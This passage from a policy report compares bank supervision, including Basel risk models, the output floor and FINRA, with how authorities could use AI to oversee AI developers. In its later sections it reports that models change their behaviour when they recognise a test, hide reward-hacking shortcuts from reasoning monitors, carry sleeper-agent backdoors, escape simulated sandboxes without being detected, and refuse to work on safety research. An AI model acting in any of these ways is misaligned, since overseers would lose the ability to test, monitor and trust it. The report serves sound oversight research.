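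*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) comes unusually close to a controlled comparison of federal and state bank supervisors. The two take turns examining many American banks on a schedule set by law, so neither chooses when to examine a bank. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient because they worried more about the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. Although the difference looks like capture by local banks, the study found no support for self-interest, such as hopes of a job in banking, as an explanation.

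### Banks' own risk models

The closest financial precedent for an authority that relies on an overseen company's model is a set of international rules called Basel II. Under the earlier rules, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe or shaky the company was. Banks therefore had a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who pay more interest for the same capital. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to repay within the next year. An official formula turned the estimate into a risk weight:

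capital = 8% × risk weight × loan

The risk weight rises with the probability of default, steeply at first and then more slowly. If a bank estimates that probability at 0.38 per cent, the weight is about 65 per cent, so an unsecured loan of €1 million needs roughly €52,000 of capital instead of €80,000. Supervisors approved each model, but the bank built it, supplied its inputs and saved money when its estimates were low.

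*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how accurate the banks' estimates were, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, the 45 that adopted the new approach made about half of the lending. These banks moved their loans over in stages because supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. In the meantime, the banks reported default estimates for all their corporate loans, though an estimate affected how much capital a bank needed only where supervisors had approved the model.

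A company might borrow from two of the 45 banks, one where the estimate set the capital requirement and one where it didn't. Both banks were predicting the same event, but the estimates that set capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower for the same company in the same year. At the median estimate of 0.38 per cent, correcting a gap of that size would raise required capital by about 13 to 17 per cent.

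The loans with lower estimates weren't safer. Each year from 2008 to 2012, between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent of the loans under approved models defaulted, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 per cent of the others. The table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups by the bank's estimate. The capital figures are for unsecured lending.

| Bank's estimated chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100, using estimates | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
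|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates throughout would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 per cent. This is a rough total from five years that included a deep recession. Comparing two banks' predictions for the same company gives better evidence, because a recession affects both predictions.

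Banks may have underestimated the risk without meaning to. The bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will offer it the best terms and win the loan, so new loans will tend to have over-optimistic estimates even if no bank lowers one on purpose. The timing fits this explanation, since banks didn't cut their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules reached them, and the errors were larger for loans made after the reform. But banks also charged more interest on the loans they rated as safer, 8.8 per cent on average against 7.9 per cent, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same company than other banks did.

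American data support the same conclusion. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied loans that several banks make jointly. They compared risk estimates from 15 very large banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25 per cent below the median and another's 69 per cent above it. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 points lower. The link held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so it can't just reflect some banks being consistently more optimistic than others. It was also stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The published version, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, reached the same conclusion.

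The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the worst understatement among the safest borrowers and explained that a small cut in those estimates saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that weakly capitalised banks understated risk most for risky borrowers and explained that those estimates need a larger cut to save the same amount. Because the same incentive can explain both patterns, neither is strong evidence for it. The difference may come partly from measurement, since Plosser and Santos measured understatement in percentage points, and a risky borrower's estimate can fall by more points. They also compared banks only with each other, so if every bank had understated a risk, the median would have been too low and no bank would have stood out.

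### How supervisors responded

Behn and colleagues leave open whether the German supervisors were captured or merely naive. Large banks gained from the new rules and increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks, which is consistent with capture. But supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, with too little data on each to prove bias, and they couldn't see the interest rates. The researchers found the pattern by pooling the data from all the models. The evidence therefore shows more clearly that a firm's model can mislead honest supervisors than that it captured them.

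Supervisors did eventually act, which also counts against lasting capture. From 2017 the ECB ran more than 200 on-site examinations of banks' models. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) sets out new limits that international supervisors agreed in December of that year. The committee, which writes the global standards for banks, accepted that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set the capital requirement. It put minimum values on banks' estimates, stopped banks from using internal models for shares, and restricted the use of those models for lending to large companies and financial institutions. It also wanted to restore trust in banks' reported capital ratios, which many people had stopped believing at the height of the 2008 crisis (Basel Committee, *Basel III*, 2017).

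The best-known limit is the output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, its capital requirement rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. Supervisors can apply the floor without proving that any model is wrong. Mario Draghi, who chaired the group that approved the new limits, said the aim was to stop banks from using their own models to cut their capital needs imprudently, not to increase capital overall, according to American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules*.

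The fix has been slow. The committee planned to phase the floor in between 2022 and 2027, but countries have fallen behind. Britain intends to apply most of the package from January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). In March 2026 the US agencies proposed going further for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, by dropping the capital calculations for lending that rely on banks' own models (Orrick, 2026). Banks could still use models for trading risks, with approval for each trading desk, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December to expect a final vote by the end of the month. The vote would come nearly twenty years after German banks began using the models.

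### FINRA and the case for self-regulation

An industry can also fund its overseer and help run it. Brokers' fees fund FINRA, and its member firms elect some of its governors. But FINRA's by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber insiders. The SEC must also approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

FINRA is unusual because the firms it regulates vote on who sits on its board. Their funding matters less than it seems to, since financial firms also pay for Britain's FCA, through compulsory fees, but don't vote for its board members.

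The arrangement lets FINRA draw on people who know how brokers make money and set standards of conduct above the legal minimum, without taxpayer funding. Most brokers also want it to catch manipulators, who cheat brokers' customers and damage the industry's reputation. Capture is a greater danger where nearly every member profits from a practice, such as charging a lucrative commission, because no majority then wants it stopped. How well FINRA catches spoofers is therefore weak evidence of whether it is captured.

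*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI, in which governments authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse their models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which methods of oversight work.

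But most brokers that deal with the American public have to join FINRA, while developers under this scheme could choose between overseers or reject them all. Competition between overseers might reward leniency as well as technical skill and speed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and would have the government oversee the private bodies. The government would then need enough expertise of its own to judge which overseers are too lenient.

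### When the overseen company makes the tool

An authority that oversees AI developers could face the Basel problem in its own work. It might read safety reports or grade tests with a model made by a company it oversees. That company could change the model or cut off access, and its interests differ from the public's. The authority might not notice bias in the model's output, which could then distort its judgement even though no one had persuaded it of anything. Each step of this argument needs checking.

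An AI authority is likely, but not certain, to rely on models from companies it oversees. Financial supervisors already use products such as ChatGPT for routine drafting, but few of them oversee the companies that make these products. An AI authority that wants the most capable model has to choose among a handful of companies, nearly all of which it would oversee. How much this matters depends on the task. Using a model to translate a report gives it less influence than using it to decide whether the report is adequate.

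The company controls the model when it runs on the company's computers. Ball notes that developers already update their models almost weekly. Banks couldn't change an approved risk model without the supervisor's permission, but the estimates still came out low. A company could also withdraw a model for ordinary commercial reasons just as the authority was about to rule on it. Officials might hesitate to provoke a supplier they couldn't do without.

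Companies share the public's interest in preventing a disaster, which would hurt them too, but their interests differ on how strict the rules should be. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would not have required outside evaluators of AI models to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

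The episode shows that a developer and safety advocates wanted different laws, and it would be worrying if Congress had nobody who could spot what the developer's draft left out. It does not amount to capture, because companies lobby all the time and a developer that drafts binding rules for itself may know things that legislators need to hear.

The hardest question is whether an authority could notice a bias in its AI tools. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A company could in principle hide a preference for its own products in the same way. But this would be very risky, because several employees would probably know and any of them could expose it.

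That check depends on employees feeling free to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

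Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the investigation. Any company may dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and evaluators' access depends partly on companies trusting that their secrets are safe. But colleagues can't judge the evidence either, and some may say less to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct.

### Do AI judges favour their makers?

A bias could also arise without anyone intending it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared AI judges with human ones. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and an early version of Claude about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers thought their data too limited to determine whether the models were biased towards themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery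 and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to recognise their own writing better also came to favour it more.

Recent models still show this tendency. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is stronger evidence of bias than high scores for their own answers would be, because those answers may deserve the scores.

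These results concern a model's own text and don't show that a model judges its maker leniently. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) found that models prefer text that is more predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it. This preference is no reason to expect a model to excuse a missing test in a report by its maker's lawyers.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores than they should have to their own answers and to those of other models in the same family. An authority that used one company's model to grade answers from the company's next model could therefore get inflated scores. That is a good reason to use a different grader, apart from how often AI judges are wrong about safety research. Nobody seems to have shown the same favouritism in judgements about a maker's conduct or policies.

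### Keeping the maker out of the verdict

The simplest precaution is never to use a company's model to judge that company. But the obvious substitute is a rival's model, and the rival gains from a harsh verdict. An authority could use models from three companies and take the majority verdict, which protects against a bias that only one model has. If all three have learned the industry's view of what counts as a reasonable safety plan, their agreement will hide that shared bias, just as the median bank estimate would have hidden an error that every bank shared.

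If the authority runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, the company cannot secretly change that copy or suddenly withdraw it. But the copy keeps any bias the model had when it arrived, and it gradually falls behind newer models. The company would also have to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, and the authority would have to guard them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid that negotiation. The best are some months behind the leading closed models. This lag hardly matters for comparing this year's safety report with last year's, but may matter a lot for probing what the newest model can do. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have their own interests and may also fall under the authority's supervision. But the authority can test a downloaded model as often as it likes without the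 maker seeing the questions.

Planted cases could detect some kinds of favouritism. The authority might write 200 safety reports and make two copies of each, identical except that one names the tool's maker and the other names a rival. Suppose the tool gives both copies the same grade in 160 pairs, grades the maker's copy higher in 30 and grades the rival's copy higher in 10. If the tool were unbiased between the two, a split this uneven among the 40 unequal pairs would happen about twice in 1,000 tries. The test would miss a tool that favours its maker's writing style regardless of the name on the report, or one biased equally towards all developers.

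The authority could also copy the output floor, which limits the damage from a bias that nobody has detected. Suppose a simple rule, based on a developer's number of users and past incidents, calls for 100 hours of human review a year. The AI tool could recommend more or fewer hours, but never fewer than 72.5, so a tool that favoured its maker could reduce the maker's review by at most 27.5 hours. The drawback is that staff would spend some hours reviewing developers that didn't need it.

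## How supervised firms and tested models adapt to automated scrutiny

If a rule sets review hours by counting past incidents, a developer can get less review by having fewer incidents or by classifying fewer events as incidents. Reclassifying events is a form of strategic adaptation, in which a firm changes the measure that determines how closely an authority examines it without changing its conduct. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control.

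### Adaptation, honest compliance and ageing models

Under the scoring formula for small lenders given earlier, a lender with two late returns scores 0.35 if it grew by more than 30 per cent in a year and 0.14 if it didn't. A lender that knows the threshold could postpone a few loans from December to January and report growth of 29 per cent. Its score would fall by more than half, but it would be just as risky as before. A lender that really tightens its standards also lowers its score, but it becomes safer too.

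A model can also go wrong when lenders don't react to it. If interest rates fall and most lenders grow by 40 per cent, fast growth no longer separates dangerous lenders from safe ones. Refitting the model to new data usually fixes this, but it doesn't stop lenders from adapting strategically, because they can learn the new threshold too.

The spread of growth figures can help supervisors tell whether lenders are responding to the threshold or the market has changed. If about 20 lenders normally fall in each two-point band of growth, but 35 report 28 to 30 per cent and only 5 report 30 to 32, lenders are probably responding to the threshold. A change in the market would shift lenders at every level of growth. The bunching doesn't show whether the 15 extra lenders slowed their lending or only moved it to January, so supervisors would still have to look at that month's loans.

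### Large banks at the end of the year

The world's largest banks can adapt to a published formula. International rules require a bank to hold extra capital if its failure would damage the whole financial system. Supervisors set the amount by scoring each bank on features such as its size and its links with other banks. A score of 130 to 229 means extra capital of 1 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and a score of 230 to 329 means 1.5 per cent. Many of the figures used in the score have traditionally come from the balance sheet on the last day of the year. A bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs €2 billion less capital if it lowers its score from 235 to 225 on that day.

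Markus Behn and other economists at the European Central Bank found in 2019 that these banks cut back a range of activities at year-end. Firms have other reasons to do this in December, but the banks with the most to gain from a lower score cut back more, which suggests that the score was part of the reason. Shrinking for a few days does not make a bank less dangerous for the rest of the year.

In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed scoring banks mostly on averages over the year. To lower an average, a bank has to be smaller for much of the year, which is closer to the rule's purpose. Evidence from repo lending (short-term lending secured on bonds) suggests that averages help. Banks measured on the last day of the quarter cut this lending sharply on that day, while American banks, measured on daily averages, cut it much less.

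### Company reports written for machines

A company can change the wording of its reports more easily than its balance sheet. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies whether American companies word their annual and quarterly reports differently when more of the readers are computer programs. Investors use these programs to score a report, for example by counting its negative words, and then trade on the score. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the American economics research organisation NBER.

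The researchers measured a company's machine readership by these downloads and by how many of its shares belonged to investors equipped with AI. They also needed a point at which companies could find out which words the programs counted as negative. The finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald provided one in 2011, when they published a list of words that are negative in financial reports. An older, general-purpose list had counted words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative, although they are routine in accounts. Investors' programs could now use the better list, and companies could read it.

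As in the study of Brazilian lenders, the researchers compared changes in two groups. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut the listed words by more than other companies did. The published version makes a similar comparison around the 2018 arrival of BERT, an early language model, and finds a stronger effect among companies with more to gain. The working paper by Cao and colleagues reports that managers at companies with many machine readers also began to sound more positive and excited, as rated by audio software.

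This is good evidence that firms adapt to automated readers, but those readers were investors. A company may raise its share price by impressing investors, but it risks a penalty if it misleads its supervisor. Supervisors also rarely publish the words they treat as warning signs. The study measures wording, so it can't show that companies hid anything. A company can avoid the word "loss" and still print the same figure. Its reports may even become more useful, because companies with many machine readers also made theirs easier for software to process. In a post about the study, Cao and colleagues list both better spread of information and manipulation as possible outcomes.

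The closest supervisory equivalent is the SEC's model for investment advisers, which linked the topics and tone of their filings to past examination results. If advisers learned to write in a more positive tone, the model would at first underestimate their risk. After retraining, it would give tone less weight, because tone would no longer predict what examiners found. The SEC would then no longer be misled by tone, but it would have lost a source of information.

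### Publishing the criteria or hiding them

Criminals have more reason to mislead a regulator's tool than companies managing their tone do. After the FCA hired Palantir for its trial, the lawyer Christopher Houssemayne told The Guardian that a bad actor "could take steps to influence that system when it reviews material" (RegTech Analyst, *Palantir wins FCA deal to mine UK financial crime data*, 2026). There is no public sign that anyone has tried this on the FCA, but it is plausible because some of the material such a tool analyses comes from the people it is meant to detect. Spoofers already do something similar when they place orders to mislead other traders' software.

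The obvious defence is secrecy. The Dutch government withheld the SyRI model even from judges so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it. Besides its legal drawbacks, secrecy prevents firms from fixing problems they don't know the authority cares about. Secrets also leak as staff move to jobs in the industry and firms tell each other who was inspected. A banking group inspected 30 times a year can work out far more about the criteria than a lender inspected once a decade, so secrecy tends to favour large firms.

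How much an authority can safely publish depends on what would happen if every firm responded. If it announces that it looks for out-of-date property valuations, lenders will update them, as it wants. But lenders who learn that pessimistic reports prompt inspections will write more optimistic reports. An authority should therefore generally publish the indicators that firms can improve only by behaving better. It has a reason to keep confidential those that merely tend to accompany trouble, which an independent examiner can still check.

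Random visits, which also correct biased inspection records, give every firm some chance of a visit that it can't reduce by adjusting its figures. They deter less than one might hope. If an authority visits 30 of 900 low-scoring lenders at random each year, each has a 1 in 30 chance of a visit. Hiding a problem pays whenever

gain from hiding > chance of a visit × penalty

To deter a lender that gains €200,000 a year by hiding bad loans, random visits would need to carry a penalty of more than €6 million, even if inspectors found the loans on every visit. Many small lenders couldn't pay that. Random visits are therefore more useful for detecting adaptation than for deterring it. Adaptation would show up as a rising share of serious breaches among low-scoring lenders.

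An authority can also change its indicators, for example by publishing 20 and drawing five by lot each year. If a lender had manipulated ten of the 20, there would be less than a 2 per cent chance that all five drawn came from those ten. But five random indicators will usually predict trouble less well than the best five, and scores from different years will be hard to compare.

Data that the firm doesn't control are probably the best protection. A lender can grade a struggling borrower as safe, but it can't change the grade another bank gives the same borrower or hide payments the borrower missed elsewhere. The researchers in Brazil and Germany used such data to tell that some lenders' grades were too generous. These data are little help with risks that only one firm can see.

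### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model produces its answers during the test, so the test can change them, whereas a loan file stays the same whoever reads it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Whether the model then behaves differently matters more to an overseer. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance".

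This kind of adaptation can happen without anyone planning it. A bank that shrinks in December does so because its managers chose to, but a model can pick up a habit in training that its developer never wanted. It also happens in more than one country. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

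In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI, found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. Stating that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's true purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and stating a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. A model may do worse in a test because, for example, it takes an artificial scenario for a puzzle in which ingenuity matters more than caution.

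A small outside experiment found that a model behaved better when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a shortcut. It did so in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same line made almost no difference (57 and 53 per cent). The result is tentative, because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used one artificial task. It also may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line hinted at what the test was for.

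If the tentative figures held generally, a model would take shortcuts in 7 per cent of the tests it recognised and 34 per cent of those it didn't. If it recognised 80 per cent of an authority's tests, the authority would measure a shortcut rate of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34 = 12.4 per cent, while the rate in ordinary use would be 34 per cent. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't fix this, since a model can recognise a test from how artificial it looks.

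Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on what counts as recognition. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the UK AI Security Institute's findings. Anthropic's figure for the model is 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, as cheema reports. Anthropic counted only runs in which signs inside the model linked this awareness to a choice it made. Neither figure measures whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, which is cheema's main complaint.

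### What models write and what they do

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile and that developers' choices could weaken it.

Google has since documented a case in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. A model in training is rewarded when its solution passes a check, so it can learn shortcuts that pass the check without doing the task properly. In one small run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts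 that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only mentions would have shown an improvement while the conduct got worse. The companies that avoided listed words adapted in much the same way, but in Google's case somebody could also measure the conduct.

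The run wasn't part of any model Google released, and one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the accidental penalty, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

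In the AI Security Institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors can't read it. In the main results, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take about six minutes.

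The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

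Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The institute has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described this ability as low across leading models. The change may be less sudden than it looks. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro already had more of the ability than any later model, but the benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when Google released the model.

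OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It reports no sign that this trend will reverse by itself, but still describes monitoring as useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

An authority could unintentionally make the problem worse by approving only models whose written reasoning contained few signs of misconduct. Developers would then have a commercial reason to train those signs away, deliberately repeating what Google did by accident. The authority would do better to exclude the reasoning from its approval criteria and use it as supervisors use a bank's internal emails, as a lead to check against what actually happened.

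## Using AI to oversee AI developers, and how far the financial comparison holds

An authority can set approval criteria for AI models only if developers need its approval, and in most countries they don't. The three best-known public bodies in this field are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the European Commission's AI Office. Only the AI Office is a supervisor in the strict sense.

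### Legal powers and staff

Britain set up AISI in 2023 to monitor the risks of advanced models but, unlike the EU, did not regulate their development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed British policy. AISI therefore relies on developers to share unreleased models. For example, it describes its tests of three Anthropic models as part of an "ongoing collaboration" with the company.

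CAISI is a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), its predecessor mostly tested models in partnership with their developers. CAISI can test open-weight models without a partnership, and in 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October 2026 US agencies recommended independent testing for the most advanced systems, but their guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

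The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate and reduce their models' risks and to report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Caputo asked in early 2025 how the office would spread its scarce resources over so many models.

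In 2025 the AI Office said it had more than 125 staff for all its work, and AISI said it had more than 100 technical staff. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups, or 120 to 160 in total. By that standard, the two AI bodies are small but not hopelessly so, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

### What AI does in each task

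None of the three bodies appears to have published an account of using AI to grade developers' safety reports. The best available evidence on how well this would work comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It reports that the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees also struggled to pick out the key findings, which are most of what a supervisor wants from a summary.

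AI does much more of the work in testing. In AISI's cyber tests, a model attacks a simulated network for hours without human help. In tests of behaviour, a second model can play the user and a third can grade the conversation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They built their test on Petri, an open-source tool released by Anthropic that uses one AI model to investigate another.

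They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models often refused to work on safety research tasks. A program that counted only sabotage would give both models a perfect score. A person had to read the transcripts, notice the refusals and decide they mattered, because refusing to help with safety research can slow it down, as sabotage can.

Developers do nearly all the monitoring of AI systems in use. No public body seems to receive a continuous feed of what people ask AI models to do or what AI agents do in response. Governments learn about this mostly from developers' reports, victims and the press.

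### The Zero Energy cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers build for others to attack. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents a well-defended company. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Testers planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges but not in this one, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

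| OpenAI model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's chief executive said they had expected the new range to go unsolved for much longer.

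The models' task was easier because AISI had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave them more access at the start than the testers had intended. The program that records whether a model has taken over the network can't detect such an error, so it would have reported a perfect score either way. People had to find the error, judge how much it mattered and report it. They also had to decide how to count unfinished runs.

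The error weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone wasn't enough to break in. But the published runs don't show how often the Astra models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Rerunning the test to find out would cost only about $2,000, based on 12 attempts at the newer model's median cost.

With AI, running a test takes little work, but designing a good one still takes skilled people months. An authority that automates its tests to save staff may instead need more people to build new test environments and check the results.

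### How well AI judges safety research

Overseeing a developer also means judging research. The authority might have to decide whether a proposed experiment would show that a model is safe, and no program can simply record the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models make this kind of judgement about proposals for AI safety research.

One of Anthropic's models wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored each one from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair the scores differ by at least two points, and the researchers said they were strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

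The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored too close to 50 per cent to rule out guessing. In November 2026 Sarah Wang ran the test on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

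The human figure is not fully reliable. Baig and colleagues often had to calculate it by combining two people's scores, because no single second researcher had rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had rated both, agreement was 83 per cent. The test also leaves out cases on which experts were unsure. Researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. An authority that hires one expert to judge a difficult safety plan may not get a reliable answer either.

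Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, getting 69 per cent right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. The researchers found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it, which could explain the difference. A supervisor would recognise the risk, because a safety report can answer every question on a form and still describe a useless test.

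Models do better when their judgements can be checked against a measured result. *TasteVal* (2026) tests judgement about experiments that produce such results, and the best model beat the expert baseline. An authority could therefore reasonably let AI predict which of two test designs will find more faults, if the authority can then run both and count the faults. It has much less reason to let AI decide whether a developer's safety plan is good enough.

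### Trade reports and the Medicare breach

The financial tools that work best rely on data that every firm must supply in the same form. American brokers have to send each day's order records to the Consolidated Audit Trail by the following morning, whether or not anything went wrong.

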